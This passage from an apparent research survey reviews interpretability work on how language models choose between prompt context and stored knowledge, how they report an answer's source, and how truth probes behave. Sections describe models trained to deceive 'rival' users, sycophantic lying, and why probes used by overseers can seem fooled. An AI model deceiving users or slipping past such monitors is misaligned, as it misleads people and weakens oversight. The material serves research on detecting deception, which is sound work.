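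Another problem was that removing more heads did not always work better. After a false paragraph, the stored answer had a probability of only 0.03. Removing the most helpful head raised this to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14. This is probably because a change in an early layer alters the input to later heads, which then behave differently.

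Li and colleagues avoid this by running the model twice. In the first run, they record the outputs of a few selected heads. In the second, they add scaled copies of those outputs, so the adjustments don't depend on activations that have already been altered. They tested this on six kinds of facts, including capitals, authors and company founders. When the prompt contained a false paragraph, the method raised the Gemma model's accuracy from 0.2% to 73.4%, close to the 78.1% it scored when the prompt didn't conflict with its memory. Instructing it to answer from memory raised accuracy to only 10.5%. The stored answers were evidently still available, even when the model almost never gave them.

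They also constructed a two-layer model to show how one head can serve both sources. The head attends to the answer given earlier in the prompt with strength $C_1$ and to the subject of the question with strength $C_2$. It copies the prompt's answer into the output with strength $C_3$ and writes the stored fact with strength $C_4$. The model gives the stored answer when

$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

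and otherwise gives the prompt's answer. Ordinary training can produce such a head in a simplified setting. Nothing in this model chooses between the sources, since the stronger signal simply wins.

### A single direction that sets reliance on the prompt

Full-sized models may have something closer to a switch. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same false sentence and question, but one included an instruction to use the sentence and the other an instruction to ignore it. The model got credit for a pair only if it answered both prompts correctly.

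Minder and colleagues then copied attention outputs from one prompt of a pair to the other. Copying those in layers 12 to 16 at the last token was enough to switch the answer. But the prompt's answer didn't become likely until after layer 24, so the earlier layers seem to carry the choice of source rather than the answer. Layer 24 was needed for both the stored answer and the prompt's answer, and Minder and colleagues suspect it loads whichever one the earlier signal indicates. This might explain why Li and colleagues found components that serve both sources.

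At layer 16, they searched for a single direction $u$ in the activations that carries the choice. They could then delete the instruction from the prompt and set the choice by hand:

$$\tilde{h} = (I - uu^\top)\,h + c\,u$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector at the last token and $u$ has length 1. The first term removes the component of $h$ along $u$, and the second replaces it with a fixed amount, with $c = 6$ for the prompt and $c = -6$ for memory. With this change, the fine-tuned model got 83% of the pairs right, compared with 95% when it had written instructions.

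The same direction worked in the standard instruction-tuned model, which had no special training for this task. With it, the model got 73% of the pairs right, far more than with written instructions. The direction worked in the base model only if the prompt included ten worked examples. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. The method worked best when the model could copy its answer from the prompt, and less well when it had to reason from the false claim.

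They found the direction by varying an instruction, so it could partly represent what the model has been told to do. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, avoid this by using the model's own choices. Before any further training, they took a model's average activations on questions where it followed a false statement and subtracted its average activations on questions where it gave its stored answer. Adding this direction in a small Qwen2.5 model made it follow the prompt on 56.9% of questions, compared with 46.0% for random directions of the same length. The random directions are needed because any large enough change to the activations can disturb an answer.

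They then trained copies of the model to follow prompts more often. The most effective method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After DPO, the model followed the prompt 96% of the time on questions like those in its training data, up from 59%. On a different set of questions, the trained model followed the prompt 42.5% of the time when they subtracted the original direction, compared with 70.1% when they subtracted a random one. Training thus seems to strengthen a mechanism the model already had.

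The evidence from attention heads supports the same conclusion. Seven or eight of the eight most important heads, out of 336, were the same before and after training. Removing them reversed 84% of the answers in the conflict task but less than 1% in a task that only required recall. Gupta and Gupta compared the heads on one kind of conflicting text, so their result is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that heads change roles between different kinds.

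The direction is only part of the mechanism. At the highest strength that passed the checks for side effects, adding it to the untrained model produced 35% of DPO's improvement. Subtracting it also increased the number of unclear replies. Gupta and Gupta scored replies by matching words, and these scores agreed only moderately with a language model's judgments. Their models had at most 7 billion parameters.

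If a model answers "Tokyo" because it was steered or told to use only the document, the answer doesn't show that it believes Tokyo is the capital of France.

### Whether the model keeps a record of its source

After an answer, a user can ask the model whether it came from the document or from its own knowledge. The reply is a source report. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, tested three hypotheses about how models produce these reports:

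- The model looks at the document again and checks whether it supports the answer.
- It checks whether the answer agrees with its stored knowledge.
- It uses a trace that the earlier computation left in the key-value cache.

A trace is possible because the cached vectors for a question depend on the text before it. The question "What is the capital of France?" produces different keys and values after a sentence about Tokyo than after a sentence about snow.

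They started with 155 candidate facts of eight kinds, such as capitals, chemical symbols and painters, and tested two OLMo and two Qwen3 models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The instructions told the model to use a relevant document even if it contradicted what the model knew, and otherwise to answer from knowledge. After the answer, the model had to name its source as "context" or "knowledge". These are the expected results for France:

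| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

For each fact, all the documents had the same number of tokens, so Afendulev and colleagues could swap cached vectors between runs position by position. They made every edit after the model had answered and before they asked about the source.

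To test the first hypothesis, they took runs in which the model had read about Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". They either deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with an irrelevant one, leaving the cached question and answer unchanged. All four models still reported "context" every time. They also inserted "The capital of France is Paris" after a model had answered "Paris" from memory, and every report remained "knowledge". The models could quote the replacement documents on request, so they had access to them. The models were therefore not producing their reports just by rereading the document.

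Afendulev and colleagues next transplanted the cached vectors for the question and answer from one run into another. Suppose the model answers "Paris" in two runs, one with the document about Paris and the other with the sentence about snow. When they copied the vectors from the Paris run into the snow run, the model reported "context" in the snow run, although that run's document still didn't mention France. The reverse transplant made the model report "knowledge" in the run with the Paris document. This happened in every eligible pair, in all four models, and also with irrelevant facts in place of neutral sentences. Nothing changed when they copied a run's own vectors back into it or used a donor with the same kind of document.

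The second hypothesis also can't fully explain the result, because the reports differ even though "Paris" agrees with the model's stored knowledge equally well in both runs. Only the trace explains the difference, although the model may have used both the document and its stored knowledge to create that trace.

In three of the four models, transplanting only the question's vectors changed 75% to 100% of the reports, while transplanting only the answer's vectors changed at most 3%. Much of the trace therefore seems to form before the model writes its answer. The trace could be a record of which source the model has selected, since Zhao and colleagues could predict the choice at that point, but it could equally be a record that the document contained an answer.

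### Changing the source report by steering

Afendulev and colleagues then tried to change the reports without a transplant. For each layer $\ell$, they computed the average difference between the cached values after a supporting document and after an irrelevant one. They did this separately for the question and the answer, marked by $s$:

$$d_\ell^{\,s} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\left(\bar{V}_{\ell,i}^{\,\text{true},s} - \bar{V}_{\ell,i}^{\,\text{irrelevant},s}\right), \qquad V'_{\ell,t} = V_{\ell,t} \pm \alpha\, d_\ell^{\,s(t)}$$

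Here $\bar{V}$ is the average value vector over the question or the answer for fact $i$, and $V_{\ell,t}$ is the value vector at token $t$. Adding the direction should produce a "context" report, and subtracting it should produce a "knowledge" report. With $\alpha = 1$, the change is as large as the average difference between the two conditions. Using the two smaller models, they fitted the directions on some kinds of facts and tested them on other kinds.

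At $\alpha = 3$, steering reversed between 98.9% and 100% of the reports, depending on the model and the kind of document. Random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. After a model had read about Tokyo and answered "Tokyo", steering could make it report that the answer came from its own knowledge. The model could still repeat the answer and quote the document correctly.

An intervention three times as large as the natural difference could push a model into a state it would never reach on its own. At $\alpha = 1$, success rates were much lower, at no more than 13% for most combinations and 43% at best. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Afendulev and colleagues copied part of a donor's keys and values into another run. They copied only the component along the fitted directions, at its natural size. This reversed 97.9% of the reports in OLMo and 100% in Qwen. When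 they transplanted everything except that component, almost no reports changed. Leaving out other directions that accounted for a similar amount of the difference between the runs had little or no effect.

The same directions also influence which answer the model gives. Afendulev and colleagues applied them while the model read the question and answered, always steering against its instructions. Steering toward memory switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Steering toward the document switched 85% of OLMo's and 73% of Qwen's. Random directions switched at most about 4%, except that they switched 24% of OLMo's answers toward the document. So the state behind the source report has some connection to the model's choice of source.

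### What these source reports can show

The experiments used only runs in which both the answer and the source report were as expected. That was 92% to 100% of runs in most conditions, and about 81% for OLMo-3-7B with irrelevant facts, mostly because it sometimes refused to answer. This selection makes sense for finding out what causes a report, but the 100% figures don't measure how accurate source reports are in general. Afendulev and colleagues also used only one wording of the source question. They got nearly the same results from the document edits and transplants with longer paragraphs from Wikipedia, but didn't try steering on those paragraphs.

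A more basic problem is that the trace may record that the document contained an answer, rather than that the model used it. After reading the Paris document, a model that already knows the capital of France could answer "Paris" from memory and still report "context" because it has just seen the answer there. The experiment counts "context" as the expected report but doesn't establish where "Paris" came from.

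Afendulev and colleagues tried to separate available evidence from its actual use by keeping the Tokyo document and instructing the model either to follow it or to prefer its own knowledge. The direction they derived from this comparison could remove "context" reports in many cases but was much worse at creating them. The direction may also partly encode the answer, because the model answers "Tokyo" under one instruction and "Paris" under the other. They leave open whether the trace records available evidence, actual use or both.

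Even a perfect source report would only partly answer whether a model believes a claim. It could show that "Tokyo" came from the document, which would help distinguish deferring to the prompt from being misinformed in training. But people can remember exactly where they read something and still believe it, and a model might likewise record the source of a claim it has accepted.

### Probes that classify an answer's source

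A probe can estimate an answer's source without asking the model. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained such probes on cases with only one available source. They checked which names in Wikipedia passages a model could supply without the passage. They removed those names, so that the model had to recall them, and left the others in, so that it had to read them.

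The probes reached a macro-F1 of up to 0.96 on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Macro-F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Without retraining, the probes were also 92% to 99% accurate on two other question sets, one that required recall and one that required reading.

In the training data, however, familiar names always came from memory and unfamiliar ones always came from the passage, so a probe could learn to recognize familiar material instead of the source. The wording of the passages was also a clue, and classifiers given only the text reached an F1 of about 0.65 to 0.67.

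Brink and colleagues ran several tests to see what their probes had learned:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| The model knows the answer, and the passage is irrelevant | The probe chose memory 92% of the time |
| The model knows the answer, and the passage also contains it | The probe chose the passage 87.1% of the time |
| The correct answer appears in an unrelated passage | The probe's score fell to about 0.72 |
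| The passage contradicts the stored answer | The macro-F1 was 0.77 to 0.81 |

The facts in the first two tests were equally familiar, so familiarity alone can't explain the probe's results. But in the second test, as with the Paris document, nobody knows which source the model used. The drop in the third test suggests that the probe partly detects whether the answer appears somewhere in the prompt.

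The contradictory passages are the best test, because the answer shows which source the model used. The probes did better on them than earlier probes trained specifically on conflicts, but much worse than on the kind of data they were trained on. This result may be partly due to word matching, since the activations came from the first token of the answer and the passage's answer was in the prompt.

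### Familiar text is not proof of recall

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, show how strong a signal of familiarity can be. They gave nine models Wikipedia passages that were either old enough to have been in the training data or too recent. For each passage, they ran the model with and without the text and measured how far its activations moved along a chosen direction $v_\ell$ at layer $\ell$:

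$$\text{LTS}_\ell = \langle h_\ell^{c} - h_\ell^{0},\ v_\ell \rangle$$

Here $h_\ell^{c}$ is the activation vector with the passage and $h_\ell^{0}$ is the one without it. A linear classifier that combined this measure across layers with some features of the output distinguished old passages from new ones with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.95. Methods based on how predictable the text was to the model reached at most 0.60.

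Yu and colleagues stress that this doesn't reveal the source of any particular answer. A model can take an answer from the page even when the document is familiar, and it can recall something similar when the document is new. They call the difference between familiarity and actual use the "proxy gap". Their measure may not isolate familiarity either, because the old and new passages also come from different periods. Results stayed fairly similar when they matched the passages by topic, but on one other benchmark the method did no better than chance.

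This objection applies less to the cache transplants than to the probes. Afendulev and colleagues compared runs with the same fact, question and answer, and the model knew the fact in both, so familiarity with the answer can't explain why the reports differed. The Paris document is a harder case for both methods. Yu and colleagues call for experiments that force a model to rely on a known source, which would test whether the methods detect which source the model used. For the Paris document, that would mean leaving the sentence in the prompt while making the model answer from memory, then checking whether the source report and the probe give "knowledge".

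## How truth probes work and what else they can measure

Truth probes are linear probes that researchers fit on true and false statements. They can use anything in the activations that correlates with truth in those statements, so the meaning of a probe's score depends on what else the true statements had in common.

### Building a truth probe

Much of the later work on such probes builds on the method in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), though other researchers had trained them before. Marks and Tegmark started with statements so simple that the models very likely knew whether they were true. Each set of statements used one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'". Some sets added "not" or joined two statements with "and" or "or".

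The next step is to choose which layer and token to take the activations from, which Marks and Tegmark did using activation patching. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and another with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one layer and token at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the model from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". Copying had an effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement and at the end of the prompt. The activations at the name probably encode which city it is, and those at the end of the prompt the verdict the model is about to write. The end of the statement was the best candidate for a judgment about the claim, so they took the activations at its period, at layer 15. For the probe, they ran each statement on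 its own, without asking the model to judge it.

They then averaged the activations of the true statements ($\mu^+$) and of the false ones ($\mu^-$) and used the difference as the probe's direction:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(h) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h)$$

They first shift all the activations so that their overall average is zero. An activation vector $h$ that lies toward the true statements then gets a score above 0.5. The usual alternative is logistic regression, which searches for the $w$ and $b$ that minimize

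$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big], \qquad p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Logistic regression only tries to get the labels right. If the direction of some other feature overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts $w$ to cancel that feature out. The resulting probe can classify well without pointing in the direction that the model itself uses.

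Marks and Tegmark tested this by adding each probe's direction to the activations of false Spanish translations and checking whether the model then labeled them true. They scored the effect from 0 (none) to 1 (the model was as confident as it was for true statements). In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction from the city statements scored 0.77, and the one from logistic regression scored 0.13. The two methods classified the translations about equally well, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses what the probe detects. In the 70B model, the two directions had nearly the same score.

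The last step is to test the probe on new topics. In the two larger models, probes fitted only on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. The two sets of sentences have almost nothing in common except that each contains both true and false statements. Probes fitted to separate likely from unlikely text transferred poorly, so the truth probes were not just measuring how predictable a sentence was. But Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that with uncontroversial statements, they can't distinguish being true from being "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

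In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show one way that learning to predict text can produce a truth direction. They trained a one-layer model on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so the accuracy of the text so far helped predict what came next. The model first memorized individual facts and much later began to separate true from false along a line. If large models learn a truth direction the same way, it might partly encode what kind of text the model is reading, which isn't quite the same as what the model believes.

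### How far a probe carries over

Later studies found more limits. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked true negations below false ones. Probes from the middle layers handled negation correctly. An early probe would fail this way if it measured whether the city and the country go together, and testing it only on ordinary statements would not reveal the problem.

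Probes also did worse when the model had to work something out. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe fitted on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe fitted on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained information about the answer that the first probe didn't pick up. Probes for arithmetic became much less accurate when a calculation had more than one step. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers. The models had at most 9 billion parameters and may not have known the answers to the hardest problems.

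For simple facts, just adding "Is the following correct?" before a statement made the probe direction nearly perpendicular to the original in many layers. A probe fitted on statements without the question may therefore be unreliable when a user asks the model to judge a claim.

The broadest test is by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They used five types of truth:

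| Type | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" |
| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" |
| Logical | "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" |
| Fictional | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information" |

In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe fitted on any one of these types worked well on the other four, but the Frodo example shows that such a probe doesn't measure only truth about the real world.

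The same probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model changed its answer to an exam question after a user who claimed to be an expert gave a different one. In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then violated the instruction, so Ying and colleagues counted true statements as the lies. A probe that followed only the facts would score near 0 with these labels, so the probes seem to have followed neither the facts nor the instruction consistently.

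A probe fitted on all the data together did well on every kind. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general and narrow truth directions, and that a probe's failure on a new topic doesn't prove that no general direction exists. But the joint probe had to classify a true statement as honest in ordinary text and as a lie after the dishonest-person prompt, so it can't be measuring factual truth alone. Fitting it also required examples of each kind of lie, which an overseer may not have.

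The model may not use the general direction, either. Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model along both kinds of direction. Most of the narrow directions slightly strengthened its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while the general direction slightly weakened it.

### When truth always coincides with something else

Suppose we fit a probe only on honest conversations, where the model has learned the correct answer and is about to give it, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The true answer and the model's next answer are always the same, so the probe could be tracking either one. Testing it on additional honest conversations can't settle which, because the two match there too. They differ only when the model is about to give a false answer, such as "Tokyo", which is the case we wanted the probe for. A property that coincides with truth in this way is called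 a confound, and the difficulty of telling which property a probe has learned is an identification problem.

Some researchers hoped to avoid it by not using truth labels. A method called contrast-consistent search takes a question, adds "Yes" to one copy ($x^+$) and "No" to the other ($x^-$), and looks for a probe that minimizes

$$\sum_i \Big( \big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2 \Big)$$

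The term in square brackets is smallest when the scores for "Yes" and "No" add up to 1. The other term discourages the probe from giving both a score of 0.5. The idea was that few things in a model other than its knowledge would be this consistent.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the formula doesn't favor knowledge. For any yes-or-no property $h$ of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, a probe with $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ is optimal. Its two scores always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the formula are 0.

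This proof shows that the formula permits such probes, not that a search will find them, so the researchers also ran experiments. They gave Chinchilla-70B movie reviews and randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". They also described Alice in the prompt as an expert whom everyone copies. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In another experiment, they wrote in the prompt that Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search then predicted her wrong answer for a new text about a company, even though she had not given one. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

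Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe for the movie reviews could just be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. This is a simpler explanation than the model representing Alice's beliefs. Ordinary logistic regression with truth labels worked well in all their experiments. Labels help when the truth and Alice's opinion differ in the fitting data, but they can't separate two properties that always agree in that data.

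Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, studied probes trained on labels of this kind. They fine-tuned small models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". On Bob's prompts, for example, a model would accept a sum whose first digit was one too high. They fitted the probes only on Alice's prompts, then applied them to Bob's. They note that the fitting data couldn't determine whether a probe should follow the correct answer or the model's output.

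In the middle layers, the probes usually followed the correct answer. To measure this, Mallen and colleagues compared them with a probe that followed Bob's mistakes and one that followed the truth in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between those two probes, and 75% when the questions were also harder than those used for fitting. Probes from later layers were less predictable. The middle-layer result is probably the most encouraging one for truth probes here, but it depended on how these models happened to represent the answers, and the choice of fitting data did nothing to guarantee it.

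### The ally and rival game

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how misleading the results can be when a probe doesn't follow the truth. The system prompt gives a model a secret bit, which is either 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with a letter, using a code that changes on every trial, so that no letter always means the same thing. If the bit is 1 and the code is L for 0 and K for 1, the trial looks like this:

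| | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Letter to write | K | L |

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on this game with rewards for telling allies the truth and for deceiving rivals. In the evaluation, the model answered falsely on every rival trial. A truth probe fitted on ally trials then scored an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, averaged over three training runs. This score might seem to show that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe or had stopped representing it.

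Neither conclusion follows. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so fitting a probe to either one is the same calculation and gives the same probe. On rival trials, the two are always opposite. Suppose the probe gives these scores on four rival trials:

| Rival trial | True bit | Prescribed answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
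| C | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

As a truth probe, it should rank A and B above C and D. Of the four pairs, only B and D are in the right order, so its AUROC is 0.25. As a probe for the prescribed answer, it should rank C and D above A and B. The other three pairs are now in the right order, so its AUROC is 0.75. Every pair is right for one label and wrong for the other, and a tie counts as half for each. For a probe fitted on ally trials, the two values on rival trials therefore always add up to 1:

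$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

So a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.006 is also an almost perfect probe for the prescribed answer, with an AUROC of 0.994. We can't tell from the low score whether the truth is still in the activations.

To find out, Jayabahu fitted another truth probe on ally and rival trials together, so that the true bit and the prescribed answer no longer always agreed. This mixed probe scored 1.000 on the same rival trials in all three runs. It isn't the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed, because a reversed probe would get the ally trials wrong. Jayabahu got similar results with other training recipes and with Llama and Qwen models. Whenever training made a model deceive nearly every rival, the ally-fitted probe scored at most 0.056 and the mixed probe scored 1.000.

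The ally-fitted probes sometimes scored above chance. Two models learned to give every rival the same answer, which was false about half the time. Their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969, even though the prescribed answer was still the opposite of the truth. In models where the ally-fitted probe failed at the final layer, it was often perfect at earlier layers, consistent with Mallen and colleagues' findings. Either outcome is compatible with the labels, and neither the rate of deception nor the confidence of the answers predicted which one occurred across setups.

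### Refitting a probe can create a difference

A similar problem arises when researchers compare prompts or versions of a model and fit a new probe for each. If the scores differ, the cause could be a difference in the model's activations or just in the probes. One remedy is a frozen probe, which researchers fit once and apply unchanged.

Jayabahu compared the two approaches with 15 system prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, which ranged from a hint that it might be unwise to reveal the bit to a strict order to lie to rivals. Jayabahu fitted the frozen probe on ally trials with one of these prompts. On rival trials with the other 14, refitted probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe always scored at least 0.875. With one prompt, both probes classified every ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Someone with only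 the refitted probe might have concluded that this prompt made the model conceal the truth.

A frozen probe can do worse than one fitted on the new task. In another test, where the model had to work out the bit instead of reading it, a mixed probe carried over from the original game fell to 0.282, while a probe fitted on the new task reached 1.000 in the deeper layers. Jayabahu recommends reporting both results.

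### What the game leaves open

The most serious limit is that the prompt states the bit. A probe that recovers it may only be detecting information copied from the prompt, just as a probe might find "Tokyo" in the activations because the document contains the word. Finding the bit still present in the final layer's activations doesn't show that the model believes anything about it.

A version in which the model must work out the bit addresses part of this. The prompt gives the lengths of two queues and a rule, for example that the bit is 1 if queue P holds fewer items than queue Q. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but for a bit the model had to work out, it did no better than guessing through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. The delay is evidence that the probe was detecting something the model had computed. But none of the models learned to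 deceive rivals reliably about a bit they had to work out, so the main result has not been reproduced in this version, where it would matter most.

The mixed probe also had the advantage of more training data, about 700 trials compared with about 350 for the ally-fitted probe. Jayabahu didn't compare them with equal amounts of data, so we can't say how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. More importantly, the mixed probe needs rival trials with known answers, and someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may have none.

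Finally, the model may not use the information that the mixed probe detects. When Jayabahu steered the reward-trained Gemma model along that probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful. This test is weak because the steering pushed every trial the same way, regardless of the true bit. But it provides no evidence that the probe detects the belief behind the model's answers.

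### Why a probe and an answer can disagree without a lie

If a good truth probe favors "Paris" and the model answers "Tokyo", the model may be lying, but there are less dramatic explanations. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared probes with the probabilities that models gave to their answers, and divided the disagreements into three kinds:

- Confabulation: the model's answer is uncertain, while the probe is confident.
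- Deception: the answer and the probe are both confident but contradict each other.
- Heterogeneity: the probe is more accurate on some questions and the answers on others.

Suppose a model gives the wrong answer a probability of 52% and the right one 48%, and the probe favors the right one. The probe counts as correct and the model as wrong, but the model was practically guessing. Liu and colleagues found that much of the probes' advantage came from uncertain cases like this, and few disagreements fit the pattern they called deception. When the probes and the models' answers were more accurate on different questions, combining them was more accurate than using either alone. That would be surprising if the probe simply detected the truth when the model lied.

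The experiments used only GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are far less capable than current models and were not trained as assistants, so the results can't be used to estimate how often today's models lie. They do show that an overseer should check how confident the model was before treating a disagreement as evidence of deception.

### Statements the model has no view on

A probe that can only choose between true and false also has to score statements about which the model knows nothing. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, use invented names for this, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They define three cases by how strongly the model's stored knowledge $K$ supports a statement $\phi$ or its negation $\neg\phi$:

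| Case | Condition |
|---|---|
| True | $P(\phi \mid K) \ge \zeta$ |
| False | $P(\neg\phi \mid K) \ge \xi$ |
| Neither | $P(\phi \mid K) < \zeta$ and $P(\neg\phi \mid K) < \xi$ |

Here $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are thresholds. An ordinary truth probe treats less support for a statement as more support for its negation, but for Staakess, the model has no support for either.

The same problem affects real places. Researchers label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false because they can check a map, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no reason to treat the statement as false. The probe then partly learns the researchers' knowledge instead of the model's. A score of 0.5 doesn't solve the problem, because it could mean the model is uncertain or the probe is poor.

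Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore fitted separate probes for true, false and neither, and combined their outputs into three probabilities. They also let the method choose among tokens instead of always using the last one. Across 16 open models, they found a distinct signal for "neither", and the signals for truth and falsehood weren't simply opposites. Common probes did not transfer reliably and were sometimes less accurate than asking the model. If an ordinary truth probe gives a low score to a document's claim about an unfamiliar town, the model may have no view on the town rather than disbelieve the document.

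Fictional statements fall between known facts and invented ones. A model has probably read many times that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, although there is no such city. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared such familiar fiction with statements about invented places, drugs and words. They put 100 statements of one kind in a prompt and then asked 21 models about real facts. After the invented statements about cities, the typical model no longer called about half of the true statements it had previously accepted true, compared with about a quarter after familiar fiction. The models could also choose "neither true nor false", so no longer choosing "true" didn't necessarily mean they thought a statement was false.

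The probes seemed far more stable than the answers. When Dies and colleagues labeled the fictional or invented statements as true, the probes' classification changed for less than 8% of the true statements. This doesn't show that the model keeps its beliefs while its answers waver, because the two tests changed different things. Dies and colleagues changed the prompt to test the answers, but to test the probes they changed the labels in the fitting data and left the model's activations as they were. The small change shows that the boundary between true and untrue statements hardly moves when a probe is fitted to different labels. To find out whether the invented statements affect the model's internal judgment, researchers would have to take the activations after the model has read those statements.

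## What truth probes read after false or altered context

Suppose a truth probe gives "The capital of France is Tokyo" a low score when a model reads the sentence by itself, but a high score when the model first reads a document about the French parliament in Tokyo. The model may have provisionally updated, so that for the rest of the conversation it treats Tokyo as the capital and draws conclusions from that. Or the probe's direction may encode which answer is correct to give in this context, which after such a document is "Tokyo". This is the identification problem again, because researchers fit most probes on plain statements, where the true answer is also the correct one to give.

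The difference matters when monitoring a model. If the context has changed the model's beliefs, the probe still shows what information the model is relying on, even when that information is false. But if the direction encodes what is correct to say in that context, a high score only means that the answer fits the context.

### How a premise changes the score of a conclusion

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, put premises in front of a hypothesis and measured how far they moved a probe's score for it. One example asks whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there, and the hypothesis is that one of the two answers is correct. The model saw each hypothesis in five settings: alone, after premises that the prompt called correct, after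 the same premises called incorrect, after unrelated premises, and after random characters. They measured the effect of a premise $q$ on a hypothesis $h$ as

$$PE = p(h; q^+) - p(h)$$

where $p(h; q^+)$ is the score after the prompt calls the premise correct and $p(h)$ is the score without it.

Relevant premises had a large effect on probe scores, even for probes fitted without any premises. With one such probe in Llama2-7B, right answers to the science questions scored 0.78 on average when the prompt called the supporting premises correct and 0.59 when it called them incorrect. Wrong answers scored 0.24 and 0.41, respectively. No layer had a probe that was both accurate and unaffected by the premises, so at least in these small models, an overseer can't avoid the influence of context just by reading a different layer.

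For many probes fitted without premises, random characters or an unrelated sentence moved the score about as far as the real premise did. Fitting the probes with premises present reduced this error but didn't remove it. Neither reading predicts these shifts, since random characters are no evidence about New York and don't change which answer is correct to give. A shift after a false document is therefore weak evidence for either reading unless it is compared with the shift after irrelevant text.

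Schouten and colleagues also tested whether the scores depended on how the prompt labeled a premise or on the model's own evaluation of it. If only the model's evaluation mattered, labeling the premise correct or incorrect would not change the scores. On the science questions, the label changed the scores a lot, and in the later layers of OLMo-7B its effect was larger after instruction tuning. They conclude that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

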